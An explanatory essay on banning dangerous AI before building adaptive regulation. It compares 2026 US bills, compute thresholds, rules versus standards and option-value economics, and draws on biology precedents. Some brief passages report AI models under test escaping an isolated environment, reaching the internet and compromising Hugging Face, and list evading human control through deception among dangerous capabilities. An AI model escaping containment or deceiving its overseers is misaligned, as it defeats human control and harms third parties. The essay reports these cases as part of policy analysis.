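# Legal bans on dangerous AI before adaptive regulation

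## What it means to prohibit first and adapt later

Most laws on dangerous technology combine bans with flexible supervision. For artificial intelligence (AI), lawmakers and scholars disagree about which should come first. A legislature can ban a dangerous kind of system now and create a regulator later, or it can create the regulator first and let the regulator decide what to ban.

Members of the US Congress introduced a bill of each kind in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though each bill defines it differently). Their bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has set safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).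 The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, bans no system in advance and would put a new officer in the Department of Commerce in charge of overseeing AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could provisionally halt a model on a preliminary determination that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would need a written finding to issue a final order. A company halfway through training a large new model would have to stop the day after the Sanders–Casar bill took effect, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could continue but would have to file some reports.

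### Bans, adaptive rules and moratoriums

A hard prohibition is a legal rule that forbids a specified thing and penalizes violations, without weighing benefits against harms in each case. A company that breaks one cannot defend itself by arguing that its system did more good than harm.

Lawmakers design adaptive regulation to be revised as evidence comes in, through a regulator's powers, scheduled reviews, licences or updated technical standards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act for this adaptability. The bill fixes no single testing method in statute. The government would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would move more slowly, starting with a federal testing programme and giving the responsible secretary 360 days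 to recommend a permanent framework to Congress.

A legislature can include a ban in an adaptive law, so the two approaches need not conflict. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany proposes statutes that change automatically when AI reaches stated milestones, and he wants legislators to consider absolute bans among those changes. Under this scheme, Congress could pass a ban today that takes effect only when models reach some benchmark.

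People who want to prohibit first and adapt later usually want a hard prohibition on the most dangerous AI systems and an interim limit on systems just short of that level, with adaptive regulation taking over when the interim limit ends. An interim limit is a restriction meant to last only until a stated condition is met, such as having a working regulator or a proven safety method. This lifting condition sets out what someone must show, and to whom, before the limit ends.

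A permanent ban has no end written into it and can be undone only by a new law, while a moratorium ends on a set date or after a set event. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as quoted by the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A fixed period makes it clear to everyone when the pause ends, but it can end even if nobody has learned anything.

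Events are harder to write well as end conditions for a ban. Sanders's data-centre bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop new construction until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from AI, an event that is easy to identify. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely, together with "strong public buy-in". Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many make a consensus. If no one can ever meet the condition, the moratorium is effectively a permanent ban.

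A ban could also end too early. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when the new department is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A government could meet that condition by hiring people and publishing rules before anyone knew how to make the systems safe. The rules might, however, be strict enough to keep most of the pause in place.

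### How developers train a frontier model, and when they learn what it can do

How companies build these systems determines what an enforcer could check. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feeds it text split into word-pieces called tokens. At each step, the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

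Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all stages of training. For the text-prediction stage, engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A network of 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (1.7 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations, which is the threshold at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

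Skills such as finding flaws in software or designing a toxin may or may not emerge as a network gets better at predicting text and completing tasks. Engineers don't program them in individually, and researchers cannot yet reliably identify them from the network's parameters, so developers test the finished or half-finished model. Early AI policy relied on two tools described in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*: capability evaluations, which measure a model against set tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, developed evaluations for cyber-attack, chemical and biological skills. These tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since better instructions or more time may bring it out.

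AI models can also cause harm during testing. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A ban on release would not prevent this kind of incident, because it applies only after testing. Lawmakers could ban building such systems instead, but that ban would have to apply before anyone knows what a system will be able to do.

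### What a ban can attach to

Lawmakers can ban a use, a capability, an outcome or an input, and an enforcer would have to look for something different in each case.

A use ban forbids certain uses of an AI system, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them accordingly. The Universal Guidelines, an early set of AI governance principles, already prohibited social scoring, according to *The AI Red Line Challenge* in Tech Policy Press. An enforcer has to observe who rated whom, from what data, and with what consequences. The software itself may be lawful when someone else uses it. Penalties typically come after the forbidden use, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI.

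A capability ban forbids building or releasing a system that can do a specified thing, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Casar told reporters that his bill would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Enforcing such a ban requires a test result, so somebody must get access to the model, design the test, and decide how much assistance counts as help. The World Economic Forum's contributors concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge; a paragraph that means nothing to a layman might give a trained chemist the missing step.

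The same article treats an AI system's behaviour separately from its use, and classes spying through webcams as unacceptable even if an AI agent does it to fulfil a legitimate human request. To enforce a ban on behaviour, an inspector would need a record of what the system did, whereas a capability ban requires a test of what it could do. Campaigners use "red line" for a limit on either uses or behaviours that they believe should never be crossed, whether or not it is law.

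An outcome-based definition identifies a forbidden system by the harm it could cause, whatever its design or size. One half of the Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence does this by covering any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An enforcer would have to act on a forecast, because after such an event there might be no enforcer left. Numerical thresholds do not remove the need to forecast. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a frontier model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A court could count the injured after an incident, but applying the definition beforehand requires judging whether the risk is "foreseeable" and "material".

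An input is something a developer needs to build the system, and inputs are the easiest of the four to see. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty or ban applies. Sanders's data-centre bill applies to earlier inputs, electricity and buildings. It covers, among other facilities, those with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or high-performance server racks. An inspector can check chip purchases, power meters and construction sites without testing the model.

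A ban based on training compute is convenient but imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a worse one, because compute is further removed from the harm. The paper recommends using compute as an initial filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, and using capability and risk thresholds for high-stakes decisions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter. A flat ban above some number of operations would make compute the deciding test. It would prohibit harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones, and it would miss more of them as developers learned to get the same abilities from less compute.

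Still, some proxy is hard to avoid when nobody can inspect a forbidden system until it exists. Several proposals therefore also restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, inputs or techniques that could lead to such a system. Casar gave the example of "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.

### Rules and standards

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes rules from standards by when their details are settled. Lawmakers supply the details of a rule when they issue it, while an adjudicator supplies the details of a standard after someone has acted. "No training run above 10²⁶ operations" is a rule. "No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk" is a standard, and a developer reading it has to guess what a court will later call unreasonable. Kaplow (1992) stressed in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic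 analysis, that this distinction is separate from how detailed a law is, so a rule can be one crude number or forty pages of specifications.

The wording of a ban can hide whether it is a hard prohibition. A statute that forbids "unreasonable risk" on pain of heavy fines ordinarily still requires someone to decide what is unreasonable by weighing a particular model's danger against its benefits. A hard prohibition rules out this case-by-case balancing. The FRONTIER Act makes the balancing explicit in its benchmark for outside verifiers, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

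Adaptive regulation can consist entirely of rules, as long as someone has the power to rewrite them. Under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year, and it would stay fixed between adjustments. Lawmakers can also divide the requirements for frontier AI among legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses how specific they should be in each. For example, a statute might require adequate precautions and let a regulator specify which tests a developer must run.

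### Five questions to ask of any limit

Statutes, treaties and company promises differ in form, but a reader can compare them by asking the same five questions: what is forbidden, who must prove what, what rules apply in the meantime, what lifts or changes the limit, and what happened in practice.

The FRONTIER Act would initially forbid nothing. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit, and the very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier. A prohibition would apply only if the Secretary of Commerce ordered a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a specific model.

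The burden of proof then falls on the Secretary, who must justify the order at an expedited hearing if the developer asks for one. A law that requires approval before release can put the burden on the developer instead. The developer could meet it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The World Economic Forum's contributors, who take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, suggest that certifying AI systems could require one. Where the science is uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the outcome, because whoever has to prove safety or danger will often be unable to.

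Two bills that list the same dangers could have opposite effects, depending on what happens if officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Each order must state the conditions for rescission, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. If officials do nothing, the model therefore goes back into service, whereas under a pause that lasts until a regulator is ready, official delay keeps the model out of service.

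The last question covers whether anyone adopted, obeyed, enforced or weakened the limit. For a recent bill, there is little to report beyond its reception. Trahan and Obernolte released a discussion draft and revised it before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

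## The reasoning for prohibiting first and for learning first

Regulators of most technologies learn from accidents. An aircraft crashes, investigators find a cracked part, and the aviation authority orders every airline to replace that part. People who want to ban dangerous AI first think this method fails when a single accident could be too big to recover from. People who would rather learn first think lawmakers who don't yet understand a technology will ban the wrong things, and that the ban may keep them from discovering the mistake.

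### Harms that nobody can undo

The argument for banning first is that some harms are permanent, such as mass deaths from an engineered virus or, at the extreme, a loss of human control over AI. Regulators mostly tighten rules after they have seen harm, which is too late for harms like these. The law should therefore keep the dangerous activity from starting until regulators have learned about it some other way.

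Two economics papers from 1974 gave this reasoning a formal basis, although they were about land and pollution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers an activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who doesn't know how much future Parisians will value the trees might use an average estimate and compare it with the benefits of the road. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

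The reason is that a city that keeps its forest can still build the road in ten years if nobody turns out to care about the trees, but it can't get an old forest back after building the road. Keeping the forest therefore lets the city act on whatever it learns later. Economists call the value of being able to do this quasi-option value, and an average leaves it out.

These results hold for all-or-nothing decisions, or where benefits rise in proportion to the size of the project, but later economists found that the effect can fail under other assumptions. Quasi-option value is also only one item among several, so a good enough project should go ahead anyway. Most importantly for AI, the value comes entirely from learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that "there is nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

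AI development has irreversible effects even without a disaster. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research itself as irreversible, because a society that has learned to build bombs will always know how. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raises the more practical problem that models can spread quickly and escape their developers' safeguards. A regulator can withdraw a company's permission to offer a model, but it can't recall every copy that people have downloaded.

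Regulation also causes irreversible losses. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) counts both the sunk costs of an environmental rule and the permanent benefits of the damage it avoids. If a ban delays a medical discovery by five years, lifting the ban cannot help the patients who died in the meantime. Advocates of bans can reply that these losses are limited, unlike the loss from human extinction. That reply is strong for the most extreme harms but weaker for less extreme ones. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, and delaying a drug could easily cause more deaths than that.

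### Control that comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know which changes it will want. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, hardly anyone in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By 1970 the effects were obvious, but the suburbs had already been built.

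Both sides can use the Collingridge dilemma to support their case. Supporters of early bans point out that a system is easiest to stop before anyone relies on it, and opponents point out that lawmakers also know least at that stage. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. An interim limit that somebody can actually lift meets that standard fairly well, and better than a permanent ban does.

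Lawmakers may not need to fully understand a technology before they start regulating it. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options recommends starting with a "negative list" of explicit prohibitions, arguing that strong public disapproval is easier to measure and more predictable than mild approval. Its candidates for the list include AI in war and AI that targets children or the elderly. The article also describes how the retailer Target used shopping data to predict, correctly, that a teenage customer was pregnant, which surprised her family. Target had broken no law, but it changed its strategy once it saw that it had violated accepted norms.

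This works well for uses that people can already picture, but less well for capabilities that no system has yet, because the public has had nothing to disapprove of.

### Rivals and lobbyists

Supporters of bans also point to competition. A company that stops work on a dangerous system by itself loses customers and staff to companies that continue, so each may keep going even if all would prefer that everyone stop. A legal ban that applies to every company removes this disadvantage.

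A national ban only binds developers within the law's reach. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted its most advanced work. If this is right, the leading country could maintain a ban for about a year before losing its lead, which is one reason competition with China is so prominent in the American debate.

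On paper, a standard such as "release no model that poses an unreasonable risk" also binds every developer equally. In practice, each company gets to argue about its own model, usually with officials who know less about it than the company does. *From Principles to Rules* favours starting with broad principles, but warns that the industry could capture its regulators. Once it is law, a ban on training runs above a stated size leaves lobbyists much less to argue about.

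They can still lobby the legislature to raise the number, and a government can quietly decline to enforce the ban. A bright line makes both easier for outsiders to spot, and drafting probably can't do more than that.

### The case for writing rules late

The opposite case begins with the cost of writing good rules. In 1992, Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. The government pays for a rule's details once, when it drafts the rule. A standard is cheaper to draft, but companies then pay lawyers to predict what a court will decide, and the court has its own costs in every case.

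The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law will apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 for each application, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million for each application. The rule is cheaper overall only if the law is applied more than ten times. Millions of drivers need to know how fast they can go, so speed limits are rules. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the models differ a lot from each other and from last year's, so on these grounds standards seem to suit them better.

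Harm matters as well as legal costs, because a company that misjudges a standard does the harm before a court rules on its conduct. Kaplow's framework can account for this because it also considers how well people comply with the law, and people comply better when they know in advance what it requires. If one wrong guess could cause a catastrophe, whether a rule would forbid the right thing matters far more than the cost of writing it.

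*From Principles to Rules* doubts that governments can write such rules yet. It proposes starting with a broad legal duty, such as requiring developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would then closely watch how each developer met that duty. They would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and might demand a safety case before each release and keep staff permanently in developers' offices. The government would urgently build up its own expertise, and regulators would turn more of the principles into specific rules as good practice emerged.

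Some of the requirements could be specific from the start. The paper reviews nine safety practices and finds, for example, that a government can already list the information developers must report about their models. It recommends much less specific requirements for preventing misuse, because the best techniques keep changing. Many developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding good answers, and then newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations might work better. A law requiring the older technique would have locked developers into it.

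The paper bases its recommendation on seven assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, and many safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can judge a company's precautions more easily than write detailed instructions. Finally, frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

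The paper concedes that anyone who rejects some of these might prefer more rules, such as a list of forbidden capabilities or a cap on training compute. American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules from in-house experts and later moved towards principles.

Some of these assumptions support the other side just as well. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a regulator can't prescribe how to do it, as the paper argues. An advocate of banning first would reply that nobody should build the model, then. Both sides accept that this knowledge is missing, but they disagree about whether close supervision could catch a dangerous model in time. The paper's position is a little awkward here because it relies on regulators to judge whether precautions are adequate while acknowledging that a rigorous science of evaluations is still a long way off.

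Anderljung and colleagues also want a system that changes with the evidence. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalized disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyber-attacks and evading human control through deception. They say their definition of frontier AI isn't precise enough for a statute. They want government, industry and others to revise safety standards quickly as the technology changes, and they would refine over time which models the standards cover. A supervisory authority could punish violations, or the government could require licenses for deployment and perhaps development.

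Their scheme can end in a prohibition, since a risk assessment could lead to a decision not to deploy a model at all, but that prohibition would come only after an inquiry and would cover only that model. A statute that banned exactly those four capabilities would miss a fifth that nobody had thought of. On the other hand, an authority that can add items to a list can usually remove them too, and companies will ask it to.

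### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and a benefit in year ten counts as much as one today. There is a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous, and after two years everyone will know whether it is. If it is dangerous and people use it during those two years, there is a 50% chance that it causes a loss of 1,000. Once people know it is dangerous, they stop using it permanently.

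Allowing the technology first gives a 95% chance of the full benefit of 100, which contributes 95 to the expected value. In the remaining 5% of cases, society gets 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 500, for a net of −480, which contributes −24. The total expected value is 71.

Suppose the government bans the technology for two years and then decides. If the technology is safe, society gets eight years of benefits, worth 80. If it is dangerous, nobody ever uses it, and society gains and loses nothing. With a 95% chance that the technology is safe, banning first has an expected value of 76. That is 5 more than the alternative, even though the government will very probably have banned something harmless.

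Bans rarely work this well. Suppose other people still build the technology abroad or in secret, so the ban prevents only 60% of the harm, and society gets none of the benefits from what they build. The remaining 40% of the expected loss is 200, and 5% of 200 is 10, so the ban is now worth 66. If the ban instead works perfectly but there is a 10% chance that officials never lift it even if the technology is safe, the ban is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 80, or 68.4. In both cases allowing first is better.

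| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Allow first, stop if dangerous | 71 |
| Ban for two years, then decide | 76 |
| Same ban, but it prevents only 60% of the harm | 66 |
| Same ban, but with a 10% chance that it never ends if the technology is safe | 68.4 |

In general, banning first is better when

e × p × q × L > b × w + (1 − p) × r × b × (T − w)

The left side is the harm the ban averts. The chance that the technology is dangerous is p, the chance that a dangerous technology causes a loss of size L if people use it during the wait is q, and the share of the harm that the ban prevents is e. The right side is the benefit lost because of the ban. The annual benefit is b, the wait lasts w years out of a total of T, and the chance that a ban on a safe technology never ends is r. In the original example, the left side is 25 and the right side is 20.

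With these numbers, the ban is no longer worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 4%, if the ban prevents less than 80% of the harm, or if the chance that it wrongly becomes permanent is above about 6.6%. The result is much less sensitive to these assumptions when the possible loss is larger. With a loss of 10,000, the ban is worthwhile even if it prevents only a tenth of the harm. This helps explain why people who fear extinction are often unmoved by the objection that a ban would be only partly effective.

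The inequality doesn't prove supporters of a ban right, because it depends on p, the chance of danger, which nobody can measure for a system that doesn't exist. Someone who thinks p is one in ten thousand will reject the ban even if L is 10,000. A ban could also increase the harm by pushing development towards less careful people. In that case e would be negative, and a larger L would strengthen the case against the ban.

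### Whether anyone learns during a ban

The example assumes that the truth comes out after two years whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn only by using it, the government faces the same gamble after a two-year ban, with only eight years of possible benefits left. That gamble is worth 52, which is 19 less than allowing the technology first. If the ban might reveal the truth, banning first is better than allowing first only when the chance of that is above 79%.

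Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model two kinds of learning. Learning by doing comes from scaling the technology up, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous. Learning by waiting comes with time, but it delays the benefits. They assume that the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and that it may know more than the regulator.

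In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the policy that does best in the worst case is what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may go at each date and moves the cap as evidence arrives. A company pays nothing below the cap and an effectively infinite penalty above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later for a better one.

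This suggests that regulators don't entirely have to choose between hard bans and adaptive rules, because a cap can be absolute today and higher next year. The cap could start at zero, which would be a ban, if much can be learned by waiting and scaling up is very dangerous. The model also assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society and can enforce its cap perfectly, and real legislatures can't take either for granted.

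Critics of a pause on AI say that researchers need the most capable models to develop safety methods. This argument has some merit. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. If governments had frozen AI before these models existed, researchers would have had to study much weaker systems with much weaker tools. *From Principles to Rules* adds that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models.

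Supporters of a ban usually reply that prohibiting more capable models would leave the existing ones available for study. Researchers could spend years on these systems, which nobody fully understands. Amodei's observation also supports this argument, since it means that useful tools for safety research already exist, and he wants to slow capability gains to allow another year or two for safety work.

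Gan's model shows what must be true for each side to be right. In the model, an AI developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI systems, and safety research. Running a powerful system creates danger every month, and so does moving to a stronger one when that happens. A pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger system, but the danger from running the current one continues.

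In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe over that period from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance to 15%. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds months of exposure to the current model.

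In the model, the critics' point becomes a question of when to start the pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning is out of date by the end, the best time to start is a little after month nine. Starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, against 44.8 for pausing at once. So even if the critics are right that later research is better, an immediate pause would still achieve most of the reduction in risk. If only one of the two conditions holds, waiting gains almost nothing. These figures illustrate a trade-off and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

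How the developer uses its computing power during the pause greatly affects how fast safety knowledge grows. In the scenario, that knowledge grows at about 2.2 times the usual rate if the computing power from capability research goes to safety, and at half the usual rate if all of it goes to serving customers. A law that only forbids new training runs would allow companies to choose serving customers, which is also more profitable. A law that required safety research would need inspectors who could tell that research apart from capability research on the same chips.

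### What AI researchers think of red lines

Some of the people who build these systems have said where they think a limit should go. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, of 182 invited, about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

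Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. This is looser than a ban, so some of the researchers who liked the idea might oppose a hard prohibition.

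A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The rule "No AI system may improve itself" describes the worry quite well, but it might also cover ordinary programming tools, and nobody knows how to test for it. The rule "No AI system may score above 80% on this benchmark" is easy to test, but a system could exceed that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous and fall short of it. Compute thresholds drift away from the underlying risk in a similar way.

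This is a serious difficulty for anyone drafting a ban. It also applies to adaptive rules, since a regulator has to measure something too, but the regulator can change the measure when it stops reflecting the danger.

Participants also raised more familiar objections. A researcher at a frontier company said verifying that everyone complied would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control. Another participant restated Collingridge's dilemma almost exactly, saying that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial work, while lines set too late would be useless. One frontier-company researcher expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach them without much happening. A former frontier-company researcher was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

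Almost all the participants favoured some kind of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their own research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and the two are compatible.

The study is small, and Field and colleagues found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations rather than at random. An AI model helped to classify their positions. The study is better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. This is one reason to take the transparency proposals seriously, because a regulator who planned to learn from such models before writing rules might not know that they existed.

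## Biological research: three limits that came before the rules

Biologists and governments have several times set a limit before working out detailed rules. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments that no safety rules covered. In 1990 Britain made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2025 it stopped funding a wider range. People who want to pause AI sometimes cite this record. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause listed gain-of-function research and human cloning as work that society had already halted.

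### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA, and to get bacteria to copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was building rings of DNA that combined SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, with a virus that infects bacteria. The bacterium most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an escaped strain carrying tumour-virus genes could give people cancer. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg lectured on this work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and that about eighty people then sat up until midnight discussing the hazards.

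On 26 July 1974, Berg and a committee that included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a resistance gene that the species did not already have, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Trust in Science*, which compares this episode with the later debate about editing human embryos, also lists bacterial toxins. The signatories were less strict about putting ordinary animal DNA into plasmids, writing that it should "not be undertaken lightly" because much animal DNA contains sequences also found in tumour viruses.

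As far as anyone knows, biologists complied, even though the signatories had no evidence that these experiments were harmful and no power to punish anyone. The letter also called for a meeting to assess the hazards, which probably helped because researchers could expect the halt to end fairly soon.

Scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they adopted two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants sorted experiments into classes and recommended a level of containment for each. This lifted most of the halt after seven months, although they still advised against a few experiments, such as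 those using genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks. Riskier work also required biological containment, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was very unlikely to find anywhere else. Researchers who wanted to do a riskier experiment now knew that a more secure laboratory or a weaker bacterium would make it permissible. The AI bills contain no conditions this concrete, because nobody yet knows what the equivalent of Curtiss's strain would be.

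NIH formed an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1974. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the 1976 guidelines also required every funded institution to set up a biosafety committee to oversee the experiments. Researchers had to satisfy these committees that their precautions fitted the experiment. NIH now requires each institutional committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the local community.

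*Tinkering with genes and embryos* notes that the first version of the guidelines was strict. It prohibited some experiments outright. Laboratories then did many experiments, and the feared harms did not appear. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no advance approval.

The guidelines themselves have lasted fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The public could comment until 19 October 2026.

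Some critics objected that scientists had set their own limits and had confined the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, didn't trust the arrangement and in 1976 imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, which lasted until a panel of residents had reviewed them. But Watson came to regret signing the letter and thought the alarm had been a mistake.

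The halt mostly stopped experiments that turned out to be safe, but it delayed them by only a few months, which is roughly the trade-off that the option-value argument recommends. It also had a less obvious drawback. *Tinkering with genes and embryos* found that biologists largely stopped discussing ideas for future genetic experiments in public once the subject became politically difficult, though they still discussed them in review articles and talks to experts. Regulators who impose a limit could therefore lose some of the information they need about future research.

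### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch. In 2011 teams under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in the wild, but critics thought a leak from a laboratory doing this work could start one.

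In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could exempt urgent work, and privately funded laboratories could legally continue. The pause was to last until the government had reviewed the risks and adopted a policy, which took a little over three years. According to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a layer of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous.

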